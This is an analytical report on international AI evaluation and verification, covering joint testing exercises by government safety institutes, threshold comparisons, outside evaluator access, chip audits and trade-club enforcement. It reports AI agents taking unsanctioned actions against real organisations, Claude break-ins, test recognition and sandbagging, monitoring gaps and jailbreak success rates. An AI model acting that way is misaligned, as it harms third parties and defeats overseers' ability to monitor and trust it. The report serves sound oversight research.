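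Britain has testing capacity to offer, and Burnham has said he will open AISI's expertise to other countries. A renewed partnership with Canada could include staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026). AISI also publishes an Engineering Playbook, with links to open-source code, which it says is meant to help other organisations build "their own AISI". Because the playbook is freely available to everyone, it cannot persuade a country to sign the Compact. Training places and joint tests are better bargaining tools, because Britain could reserve them for members.

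Such help would have to include security. AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of AISI's routine cyber tests. A new institute with less experience could easily have the same accident.

Testing capacity might even interest Washington. The American testing body, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press. In July, the two published a joint assessment of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. A well-funded partner could help the American government learn how good Chinese models are, but that probably isn't enough to make it accept a rule that delays American companies.

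American developers might put more value on a test report that every G20 member accepted, because a company could then test a model once instead of repeating the work for each market. China would be much harder to persuade, because it mainly wants better access to advanced chips, which Britain cannot offer without US agreement.

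## Can tests run in different countries be compared?

Governments have little reason to accept each other's test reports unless competent laboratories testing the same model get similar results. In late 2024, three government institutes gave one model the same school maths problems, and their first scores differed by up to 6.5 percentage points.

That was the first joint exercise by the Network, which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. Its ten members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Their exercises are the best public evidence on whether a result from one country would hold in another.

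### Why two laboratories get different results

Whether results can be compared depends a lot on how testers prompt the model. A prompt can be a bare instruction, or it can include detailed advice and several solved examples, and it can ask the model to reason step by step before it answers. For an agent, testers also choose the tools and write the program that connects the model to them.

Test results also depend on how the model is run. A language model's output is partly random, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is. Testers also limit how much text a model may produce, which can cut off a correct solution before it is finished. Companies that host the same model may run it differently, and one that compresses it to save computing power may be offering a weaker version.

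Translation can change the meaning of a question. One English prompt asked a model to help "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word for "copy", which sounds much more innocent. Grading can also vary, because graders can reasonably disagree about whether a reply on tax fraud is too helpful, whereas a maths answer is right or wrong. Human grading is slow, so testers often use a second model as the judge, but it makes mistakes too.

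### How extra attempts can move a model across a threshold

Suppose a standard requires extra safeguards once a model can solve half of 40 hacking tasks. On a single attempt, the model has a 90% chance of solving each of ten easy tasks and a 10% chance of solving each of 20 hard ones. It cannot solve the other ten.

If the chance of success on one attempt is *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For a hard task, this chance is 10% with one attempt, 41% with five and 65% with ten. The table shows the average number of tasks the model would solve at least once.

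| Attempts per task | Easy tasks solved | Hard tasks solved | Total out of 40 | Over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 11.0 (28%) | No |
| 5 | 10.0 | 8.2 | 18.2 (45%) | No |
| 10 | 10.0 | 13.0 | 23.0 (58%) | Yes |

A laboratory that allows five attempts would clear the model, and one that allows ten would not. Both would be right by their own rules. The better rule depends on the danger. A criminal who can retry unnoticed needs only one success, but if a failed attempt sets off an alarm, the success rate on the first attempt matters more.

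Real models are often this inconsistent. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model, given ten attempts at each of 79 hacking tasks, solved 45 of the tasks on some attempts but not on others. Its score would be 57 percentage points higher if one success were enough to count a task as solved than if all ten attempts had to succeed.

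### November 2024: one model, three institutes

The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, a model from Meta that anyone can download. On the maths problems, all three showed the model eight solved examples, and the Americans and Singaporeans used the same eight. The model scored 96.4% in the American test, 94.8% in the British test and 89.9% in the Singaporean test. After comparing code and transcripts, the institutes traced the gap to limits on answer length and to the way their software picked out the final answer. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

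The institutes could not fix the gap in the same way on the second test, which measured reading comprehension and included questions that had no answer. They deliberately wrote different prompts, and the same model scored 82.7 out of 100 for the United States, 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for Britain. It scored highest with the American prompts, which asked it to reason step by step and which the team had spent extra time improving.

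The American institute also ran a knowledge test in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. The solved examples in the prompts were all in English, which may have widened the gap.

These were old, easy tests of a published model. When the American and British institutes examined OpenAI's o1 before its release that December, they ran "separate but complementary tests", according to US AISI, the American institute. Dividing the work lets the institutes test for more dangers in a short time, but it doesn't show whether they would have agreed.

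### February 2025: ten languages

Singapore and Japan led the next exercise, which tested whether safeguards hold in languages other than English. The members translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages on Mistral Large, a French model, and Google's Gemma 2. Japan and Australia ran their own tests in Japanese and Mandarin. On average, human graders accepted 85.1% of one model's replies and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English.

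The AI judge was less dependable. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that it disagreed with the human graders on more than 5% of replies in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. The judge often passed replies because they opened with a warning, even though they then gave the harmful information. In one set of 400 Japanese replies, human graders found 81 unacceptable, and the judge had passed 40 of those. In a French test, a model had to keep the password "Delta012" secret. It replied that it could not reveal the password but that the password was not "Delta012", and the judge counted this as a success.

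Human graders also disagreed with each other. A French grader thought a reply about disabling copyright protection gave usable instructions, while an English grader found a very similar reply too vague to be useful. Canadian graders pointed out that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* involved nothing illegal in Canada, where the copyright had expired.

Britain led a separate set of cyber tests on Mistral Large. The tests used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, and a French benchmark of 13,000 prompts, with translations by Japan and South Korea. This time the members agreed on prompts and software beforehand, which made the results quicker to compare than in November, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

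### July 2025: agents

Every member except the United States took part in the third exercise. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The larger model passed about 46% of the tasks and the smaller one about 23%. These low pass rates reflect both unsafe behavior and ordinary mistakes, because an agent could fail by helping a fraudster, refusing a harmless request or using a tool wrongly.

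Two AI judges marked the agents' work, and both did worse than the judge used in February. Depending on the language, one disagreed with human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin they were stricter than the human graders.

Britain, the EU and Australia ran the cyber tests on two other models and changed one setting at a time. The results changed little when they reworded the prompts, removed a tool or doubled the amount of text an agent could process and produce on each task. A higher temperature made one model perform worse but not the other. Judging by the full report, UK AISI's summary of the results, *International joint testing exercise*, names the wrong model as the one that got worse, so even careful testers can misreport a setting's effect.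 The summary also warns that a low limit on text could hide what stronger models can do, so testers shouldn't assume that these settings will remain unimportant.

### June 2026: the same tasks, built twice

The Network had published no further joint exercise by October 2026, according to Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*. But two of its members ran a stricter comparison. Singapore and South Korea each designed six office tasks, such as processing a refund without revealing a customer's private records. They used the same three models, AI judge and marking criteria, but each institute built its own test environment. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, give the share of runs in which the agent did everything correctly and safely:

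| Tasks and model | Singapore's environment | South Korea's environment |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's tasks, Model A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore's tasks, Model B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore's tasks, Model C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| South Korea's tasks, Model A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| South Korea's tasks, Model B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| South Korea's tasks, Model C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Five of the six pairs are within five points of each other, which is encouraging given that separate teams built the two systems. The other pair is 23 points apart. On Singapore's tasks, Model B completed more runs correctly than either of the other models in Singapore's environment, but fewer than either in South Korea's. It handled data safely in almost every run in both environments. The two institutes' results on these tasks therefore agree about whether Model B leaked data, but not about which model did the job best.

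Two environments can also produce similar totals even when their results on some tasks differ. Model C completed 65% of runs on South Korea's tasks correctly in Singapore's environment but 50% in South Korea's. The environments differed in how the agent talked to a simulated customer, how long it could keep working and whether some of its tools were real or imitations. Baek and colleagues did not measure the effect of each difference separately.

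### The July 2026 guidance

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the first best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is meant for independent evaluators. It says they should mark every model by the same criteria but need not always give every model the same prompt, because a prompt that suits one model can make another look weaker than it is. Evaluators who want to measure each model's maximum capability may tune their prompts and settings, as the Americans did in 2024. They should do this on one set of questions, typically 70% to 80% of the total, and report results only from the rest.

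The document also recommends that evaluators record the model version, the host, the temperature and whether the safeguards were on. It advises them to run several trials, state their uncertainty, compare a sample of the AI judge's marks with human ones, and look for signs that the model cheated. With records like these, the three institutes could have found the cause of their maths gap much sooner.

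However, the document does not fix the number of attempts. Two laboratories could follow all of its advice and still put the model in the earlier example on opposite sides of the threshold, although a reader of both reports would at least see why. It also leaves open what evaluators with little money should do first and how to tell when a model has recognised a test without saying so, and it does not cover how to interpret results. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that members and companies at an earlier meeting failed to agree on how much evaluators should publish about dangerous abilities or how flexible a report template should be.

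The guidance covers only automated evaluation, in which software or a model marks the answers. The Network chose this because new evaluators will probably start there, and because automated tests are easy to run in large numbers and mark consistently. This is a sensible start, but it excludes most of the tests that matter for severe dangers, including attacks on safeguards, assessments by specialists, and studies of how much a model helps people do something they could not do alone. The guidance also leaves most of the problems of testing agents to other documents, although the models that broke into Hugging Face were working as agents. The AI Security Institute says agents will get particular attention in the Network's next round of work.

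### Do the thresholds measure the same thing?

Even if every laboratory got identical scores, developers could draw different conclusions from them. For example, three leading companies' frameworks from the first half of 2025 used quite different wording. Google and Anthropic have since revised theirs.

| Framework | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" level | Gives a novice meaningful help to create a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws by itself |
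| Anthropic, May 2025 | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon | No formal threshold |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Significantly helps someone with few resources towards causing mass casualties | Fully automates attacks on poorly defended organisations, or makes a major attack at least ten times cheaper |

The companies had much the same worry about biological weapons, but they might have needed different tests. OpenAI's definition called for a comparison with 2021, when people had worse tools than they do now. A study that compared a new model with today's search engines would therefore find less extra help, and might miss that the model had crossed OpenAI's threshold. The cyber thresholds differed more. A model that could take over a badly defended company but not a well-defended one might cross Google's threshold and not OpenAI's.

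China's government uses a different kind of scale. Version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, sorts risks into five grades according to where people use a system, how widely they use it and how capable it is. China has since issued version 3.0. Under version 2.0, the same model could receive one grade in a hospital and another in a video game, so nobody could tell from the grade whether the model had crossed an American company's threshold.

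Some Chinese researchers use a scale much closer to the American ones. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, published a framework with "yellow lines" that give early warning of a dangerous ability and "red lines" that a model must not cross. Those lines would probably be easier to compare with a company's thresholds than the Chinese government's grades would be.

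### What the wider membership added

Britain and the United States could have run the first exercise by themselves, but without Singapore's much lower maths score they might never have looked for the fault in the software, because their own scores were only 1.6 points apart. Singapore also had a leading part in all three Network exercises and ran tests in each.

Japan's tests found a weakness that an English test would have understated. Attempts to override one model's instructions worked 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. An attacker can choose the language, so a model's safeguards are only as strong as they are in its weakest language. South Korea checked whether temperature affected how safely an agent behaved and found no significant effect. It also rebuilt Singapore's tests a year later, which provided the best evidence so far on whether results can be reproduced.

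Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Its graders found replies in Kiswahili that explained part of an illegal act before refusing to help. They also found that the AI judge had failed to recognise a plain refusal that began with the words for "Sorry, I can't".

However, Kenya had less control over the tests than this list suggests. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model in any exercise, and Singapore ran Kenya's tasks and supplied the marking rules. The records may be incomplete. They also show no model runs by Canada, so a lack of money may not fully explain why none are recorded for Kenya. But if Kenya cannot repeat a test, it has to trust the institutes that can.

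A smaller group could also have hired people who speak the languages. Canada's institute, for example, assessed Telugu, although India is not a member of the Network. But it relied on one native speaker, and Telugu was among the languages where the AI judges did worst. An Indian institute could have supplied more graders and more local knowledge.

The case for wide membership is strongest for tests of safeguards, fraud and grading, because language and local law change the results. It is weaker for tests of whether a model can design a weapon or break into a network, because an attacker can use the language in which the model is most capable. A small group could reasonably keep the most sensitive of those tests to itself, but it would still need many more countries to find out whether safeguards work.

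China does not take part in the Network's exercises, so none of them has shown whether a Chinese laboratory would get the same score from the same model, or whether Chinese graders would object to the same replies. Other countries can still test a Chinese model once its developer publishes it, as Britain and the United States did with Kimi K3, and Australia's institute has graded replies in Mandarin.

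If American and Chinese testers compared their methods on a downloadable model, they could follow Singapore and South Korea and each build an environment for the same tasks. There would probably be some large gaps between their results at first. Two friendly institutes using the same tasks, models and judge still got results 23 points apart on one comparison, so a similar gap between American and Chinese results would not be good evidence that either side had cheated.

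## Can anyone check that a commitment was kept?

Two countries can agree on how to test a model and still be misled if a developer skips the test, or tests one version and releases another. Verification means checking that someone kept a commitment, using evidence they could not easily fake. For a testing standard, this means checking whether the state adopted the rule, whether the developer ran the test, and whether the test showed what the developer claimed. People often merge these three questions.

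### The law, the test and the result

Anyone can check whether a state adopted a rule, because most countries publish their laws. It takes more work to find out whether the state applies it. A government could copy a testing standard into law and then give the regulator no staff. Budgets, fines and court cases would reveal this, but if the government privately assured a favoured company that nobody would enforce the rule, there might be no public record.

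Most of the evidence that a developer ran a test is inside the company, including transcripts (records of what the model wrote and did), logs of computing time and the memories of the staff involved. An outsider also needs to know that the developer tested the same model it later released. A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file that contains the model, can help with this. In practice, any change to the file produces a different code, so an evaluator who records the code during the test can later check that the released model matches, without showing the file to anyone else. The fingerprint doesn't cover the tools or safeguards around the model, which the developer could still change.

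Even for people with full access, the hardest thing to check is whether the result supports the developer's claim. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic acknowledged in its 2026 risk report that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual. It might also "sandbag", or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, either because someone told it to or by its own choice. In either case, the transcripts could be complete and genuine but still misleading.

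Many claims are also too vague to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worried that people were talking about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science could support it. Companies rarely make structured claims about risk that an outsider could show to be true or false. They report scores on tests of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend), but it is hard to know whether training simply taught the model to do well on those tests. Nicolas Miailhe pointed out in The Korea Times that nine of the twelve leading AI companies had set thresholds for extra caution, but with no common benchmark. Without one, a verifier could confirm only that each company had followed its own rules.

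Claims about specific abilities are easier to check. If a developer reports that its model can take over a simulated network, an evaluator can repeat the test. A report that the model cannot is weaker evidence, since a more skilful tester might have succeeded.

### Six ways to check

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) lists ten ways to check compliance with an agreement, grouped partly by how much the inspected state has to cooperate. Rivals can study satellite images of data centres without the state's permission but need it to go inside. Most of the methods are meant to detect secret training runs and data centres, so they cover only part of what would need checking under a testing standard.

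The table starts with the methods that intrude least on a developer or state.

| Method | What it can reveal | Secrets at risk | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published reports | Which tests a developer says it ran, and how it reasoned from the results | Few, because the developer chooses what to publish | In use |
| Whistleblower channels | Skipped tests, ignored warnings and false reports | Whatever the employee knows | Usable now, but legal protection varies by country |
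| Evaluators with staff-like access | Differences between a company's claims and its records | Training methods, business plans and weaknesses in safeguards | Under way at Anthropic, after a short pilot at OpenAI |
| Peer review of regulators | Laws that nobody enforces | Some of the regulator's files | Common in finance and aviation, but not for frontier AI |
| Records from compute providers | Large training runs that nobody declared | Who the customers are and how much computing they use | Providers have records, but no international system collects them |
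| Inspection of data centres and chips | Missing, undeclared or misused chips | The layout of a site and possibly the models on it | Visits are possible with permission; much of the specialised technology does not exist yet |

### What companies publish and what employees disclose

A detailed public report at least gives critics specific claims to dispute. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, divides its case on misalignment (a model acting on aims that its developer did not intend) into eight claims. Three of them are that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can hide, that known misalignment would probably do little harm, and that the company has considered the right threats. The report also lists ways in which Anthropic might be wrong. But Anthropic removed some of the evidence from the public version.

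A report also contains only what the company found. In July, Anthropic searched for break-ins by Claude and found three, but the search relied on an AI agent to save time and missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August while collecting material to share with METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and found a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much larger search that followed. A first scan of about 481 million transcripts picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found no other case as serious.

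Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing its mistake. But the episode suggests that preparing for an outside review can uncover things a company's own search missed. The larger search also relied on an Anthropic model to review the behaviour of Anthropic's models, which an outside investigator might not accept.

Employees can say what a report leaves out. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in autumn 2026 and wrote that AI companies weren't being nearly careful enough. Someone in that position might know that a manager had cut a test short or that a published sentence was misleading, and inspecting a data centre would reveal neither.

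Resignation is a crude way to report a problem, however, because people who resign lose their salary and their access to the evidence. A confidential channel to a regulator, which the governments behind the Paris Declaration promised to offer, would let employees report problems without resigning. Even then, a lack of reports would prove little, because employees might not have noticed a problem or might be afraid to report it.

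Whistleblowers face more risk in some countries than in others. California passed a law in 2025 that protects some employees of frontier developers who report serious dangers. An engineer in a country that treats such information as a state secret could go to prison. Whistleblowers would therefore probably reveal more about American companies than Chinese ones, and an agreement between the two countries that relied mainly on whistleblowers would be lopsided.

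### Evaluators inside the company

Evaluators with staff-like access can read internal documents, question staff and ask for test runs left out of a report, so they don't have to wait for an employee to come forward. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. The access excluded customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

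Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators are meant to examine that material and report their conclusions to the public. At the lowest of three planned access levels, they investigate a narrow subject and need Anthropic's approval to publish. At the two higher levels, Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require limited redactions. Evaluators may criticise these redactions in public, but may not reveal what Anthropic removed.

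In a pilot review between 21 July and 11 August, the non-profits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to study the system that monitors the company's AI agents. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI later told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The public got only a broad summary of the 61-page report OpenAI received, and the evaluators could not disclose whether OpenAI had redacted anything from the summary.

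Keeping the details of such weaknesses private is sensible, at least until the company fixes them. But a foreign government that read only the summary could not tell how serious the weaknesses were or whether the fixes worked.

Developers also decide which evaluators get access. Anthropic requires its evaluators to be independent, and METR runs on donations and takes no payment for its work, though companies give it free use of their models, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, is less independent, because Anthropic pays it for the work and the two companies already run a joint business group. An open letter from a group of evaluators, cited in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, argued that embedded evaluators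 should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

Even a donor-funded evaluator needs the company's permission for access. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), this arrangement falls far short of the independence expected of bank examiners. A bank cannot choose or refuse its examiner. A government could give AI evaluators similar protection by requiring companies by law to grant access and by assigning the evaluators itself.

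Evaluators also become targets for thieves, since one group may hold secrets from several competing companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR (2026) believed that the attackers had obtained nothing sensitive, but treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. An international body with access to every leading developer would attract much better-equipped attackers.

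### METR's review of October 2026

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how access affects what outsiders can conclude. In its August report, Anthropic argued that the models it had in July posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had agreed to do the work before METR received staff-like access, and they used only the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but redacted nothing. Its comments led to minor changes but did not alter any conclusion.

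Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. If so, that conclusion may not hold beyond the next model or two, and a government that read only the words "low risk" would miss this.

The reviewers thought Anthropic's report fell far short of ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that the assessment's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring looked weaker than the public evidence suggested. So even from this limited review, outsiders learned something they could not have learned from the published report.

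Jurkovic and colleagues could judge whether the evidence Anthropic described supported its conclusion, but they did not check the underlying records. They largely had to take the company's word that it had run the tests as described and had left out nothing important. An earlier METR review, of Anthropic's pilot report in 2025, drew on drafts of the report and other material from the company. METR's March 2026 review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6 had already raised the possibility that models' awareness of being tested had weakened the results, a problem that more documents would not solve.

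Two weeks after the October review, METR published a much deeper one. Four researchers had spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If a standard required action at a threshold, the developer's duty to act would depend on how a disagreement like this was resolved. The two reviews covered different dangers, though, so better access may not explain why METR disagreed with the company this time.

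METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to list important evidence it could not discuss. Its researchers were uncertain and disagreed on some points. Outsiders cannot settle those disagreements because they cannot see the data behind them, so they have to trust the researchers' judgement.

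The limited review was published without redactions, but the deeper one omitted most of its best evidence. That may be hard to avoid, since evaluators who see more valuable secrets have more to protect. Deep access therefore produces good evidence for the evaluators and anyone they are allowed to share it with, but much weaker evidence for everyone else. An international standard would need to specify which governments can see the full report.

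### Reviewing the regulators

Governments could avoid handling most of these secrets by checking each other's regulators instead of each other's developers. The Financial Action Task Force already does this for rules against money laundering. Officials from other countries read a member's laws, visit its agencies, and grade separately whether the laws meet the standard and whether they work in practice. The United States and China have both gone through these reviews, so rivals can accept the method.

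For frontier AI, reviewers could ask how many qualified testers a regulator employs, how it chooses models to examine and what it did the last time a model failed a test. They could read some of the regulator's files without taking a model or a dangerous test question out of the country. This would show whether a state applied its rule and give some indication of whether its developers ran their tests. But a developer that had fooled its own regulator would probably fool the reviewers too, and governments sometimes review each other leniently because they expect to be reviewed in turn.

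At the federal level, the United States relies mainly on the voluntary Accord, so reviewers today would have companies' promises to assess but very little law.

### Counting plutonium and counting chips

Physical inspections can work without much goodwill, as nuclear safeguards show. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't secretly divert nuclear material to weapons, and much of its work is bookkeeping. If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships out 30 kg, it should have 90 kg left. If inspectors find only 82 kg, the missing 8 kg is what the IAEA treats as enough to make a bomb possible. When findings are ambiguous, inspectors often have to count everything again, which is slow and expensive, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a technical survey that started from an IAEA framework.

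An inspector cannot weigh a model's abilities in this way. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. Chips are the closest equivalent to plutonium because they are physical objects that only a few companies can make. Belfield found that many steps in the AI supply chain involve only one to three companies, while each sensitive good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group covers has 6 to 59 manufacturers. He proposed giving each advanced chip a unique number, recording every change of owner and auditing chips at random.

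Random audits can detect violations with relatively few checks. Suppose an operator uses 1% of its registered chips for an undeclared training run, and an inspector who checks one of those chips will recognise the misuse. With 100 random checks, the chance of finding at least one of them is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With 300 checks it is about 95%, whether the site has 50,000 chips or a million. But the method only covers registered chips.

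Inspectors could use records from compute providers to decide where to look. For billing, a cloud company keeps track of which customers rented chips, how many and for how long. The US government started to require reports on large data centres and training runs under a 2023 order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Belfield suggested that auditors receive anonymous usage reports and compare them with checks on the chips. In one proposal he described, an auditor sends a small mathematical challenge to a randomly chosen chip. A late answer may mean that the chip is busy with something its operator has not declared, but the auditor can't tell from this test what the chip is computing.

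These records are much less useful when the developer owns the data centre, as Google does, because the company being checked then supplies the evidence. Inspectors would have to visit to confirm how many chips are there and whether anyone has tampered with them, but a visit also brings foreigners close to some of the company's most valuable secrets. According to Belfield, no AI company in 2024 had security that was likely to stop criminal gangs or disloyal insiders, let alone a foreign intelligence service.

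Better technology could make inspections less intrusive. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six layers of checks, including security features built into chips, separate devices that monitor the chips, and interviews and whistleblower programmes for staff. If one layer failed, the others might still detect a violation. Much of the hardware has yet to be built or tested against a determined state. Scher and Thiergart (2024) reached a similar view of the technology in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, but argued that greater access, such as visits to data centres, could often take its place. Governments that want to start soon would therefore have to accept more intrusive inspections than if they waited.

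Even a perfect count of chips would not show whether a developer had tested anything, and it would be a limited measure of danger. Eight kilograms of plutonium is about as dangerous now as it was in 1970, but developers keep finding ways to train more capable models on the same number of chips. Running a dangerous model also takes far fewer chips than training it did.

Nuclear inspectors have also been fooled. In the 1980s they regularly visited Iraq's declared sites while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly at undeclared ones. They uncovered it only after the Gulf War in 1991. The IAEA has since gained broader powers in countries that agree to them. An undeclared data centre would be a similar problem, although a very large one is hard to hide. Belfield projected that a leading training run in 2030 could need 5 gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people.

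### Allies, rivals and the choice of members

Staff-like access needs the most trust. The US government is very unlikely to let Chinese evaluators work inside OpenAI, and for a time it stopped even Britain's AISI from getting early access to American models. For now, this method can work within one country or among close allies whose governments are willing to share the full reports. Those allies are also the only outsiders who could check in any depth whether a test showed what the developer claimed.

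Rivals can more easily check things they can count from a distance. Under a 1987 treaty, American inspectors spent years outside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, measuring and scanning what came out of the gates. They did not need to see how the workers built the missiles. Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. The United States and China could similarly count chips and measure electricity use to enforce a limit on the size of training runs. They could not confirm in this way that a developer had run a cyber test honestly. For that, each country would have to rely on the other's regulator, with peer review as a partial check.

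So a small group is better for verifying test results, but counting chips works better with many members, because it needs the countries in the chip supply chain and every country that hosts a large data centre. Chinese companies already rent computing power abroad, and a site in a country outside the agreement would go unchecked, as Iraq's undeclared facilities did. Reviews of regulators also suit a wide membership. The UN's aviation agency has 193 member states, many of which build no aircraft, and it audits how well they oversee air safety.

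Countries that joined only the wider arrangement would know where the chips were and whether the United States and China had working regulators. They would still have to take the test results on trust, unless the smaller group let some of their evaluators read the full reports.

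## What would make states and developers comply?

Inspectors can find out that a country has stopped testing its developers' models, but there is no world police force to make it start again. Other states can still make the breach expensive, mostly by refusing to trade with that country.

### A club that penalises outsiders

Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country could benefit from other countries' emission cuts without making any of its own. In 2015, the economist William Nordhaus proposed to discourage this with a climate club whose members would agree on a target carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In his simulations, coalitions without a penalty survived only if they required very small cuts, while a small tariff could sustain a large coalition with deep cuts.

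A testing agreement has the same problem, because a state that skips the tests still benefits from safer foreign models. Suppose a state that complies with a testing standard loses 5, mainly from delayed products, and gains 2 in safety. It would lose 3 overall by joining, so it stays out. Now suppose a coalition stops trading AI products and chips with outsiders. If the state's trade in these goods is worth 10 and the coalition accounts for a share *s* of it, the state loses 10*s* by staying out. It joins if 10*s* is more than 3, so the coalition must account for over 30% of the state's trade in these goods.

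| State | Net cost of joining | Trade it could still lose | Share the coalition needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trading state | 3 | 10 | Over 30% |
| Same state, after others have already cut off 6 of its trade | 3 | 4 | Over 75% |
| Largely self-sufficient power | 3 | 3 | No coalition is large enough |
| Self-sufficient power that members pay 1.5 to join | 1.5 | 3 | Over 50% |

Even if every other country joined, the self-sufficient power would only break even by complying. A payment gives it a reason to comply, because it gets the money only if it joins.

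The same arithmetic makes clubs fragile. If a coalition accounts for 35% of the ordinary state's trade and a member with 10% leaves, the remaining 25% is too little to keep the state in. If that state leaves, others may follow.

The example also leaves out what exclusion costs the members. A tariff at least earns them some money, so they have a reason to keep charging it. A ban on the best AI models would hurt their own businesses, so an outsider might reasonably doubt that they would keep it up.

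### Trager's proposal

In December 2026, Trager (2026), who co-directs an Oxford University initiative on AI governance, proposed a club of this kind in the magazine Foreign Affairs. He thought the United States and China were unlikely to agree on a binding treaty soon. He suggested instead that a new standards body certify countries that regulate AI properly and flag those that do not. Members would trade AI technology only with countries that met the standards.

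The standards could require governments to ban models that pose severe biological risks, make developers accept outside evaluation, and allow AI to build its successors only under strict supervision. The body would read each country's laws, collect data from the companies that supply computing power, and receive information directly from leading developers under separate agreements, but it would not send inspectors into companies. According to Trager, a summit declaration could create the body within months, without a treaty.

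Members would enforce the standards themselves. They could refuse AI products whose supply chains ran through a badly regulated country, and they could stop selling that country the inputs it needs. Trager's examples of these inputs were German optical equipment, South Korean memory, chipmaking materials from Japan and Taiwan, and Dutch lithography machines, which print the patterns on chips.

He had already worked out much of this design with eleven co-authors, two of them from Microsoft. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an organisation that would certify countries, not companies. National regulators would keep control of sensitive information, and a country that could not afford its own regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies. Similarly, in aviation, the United States can bar a country's airlines if that country's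 oversight falls short of international standards.

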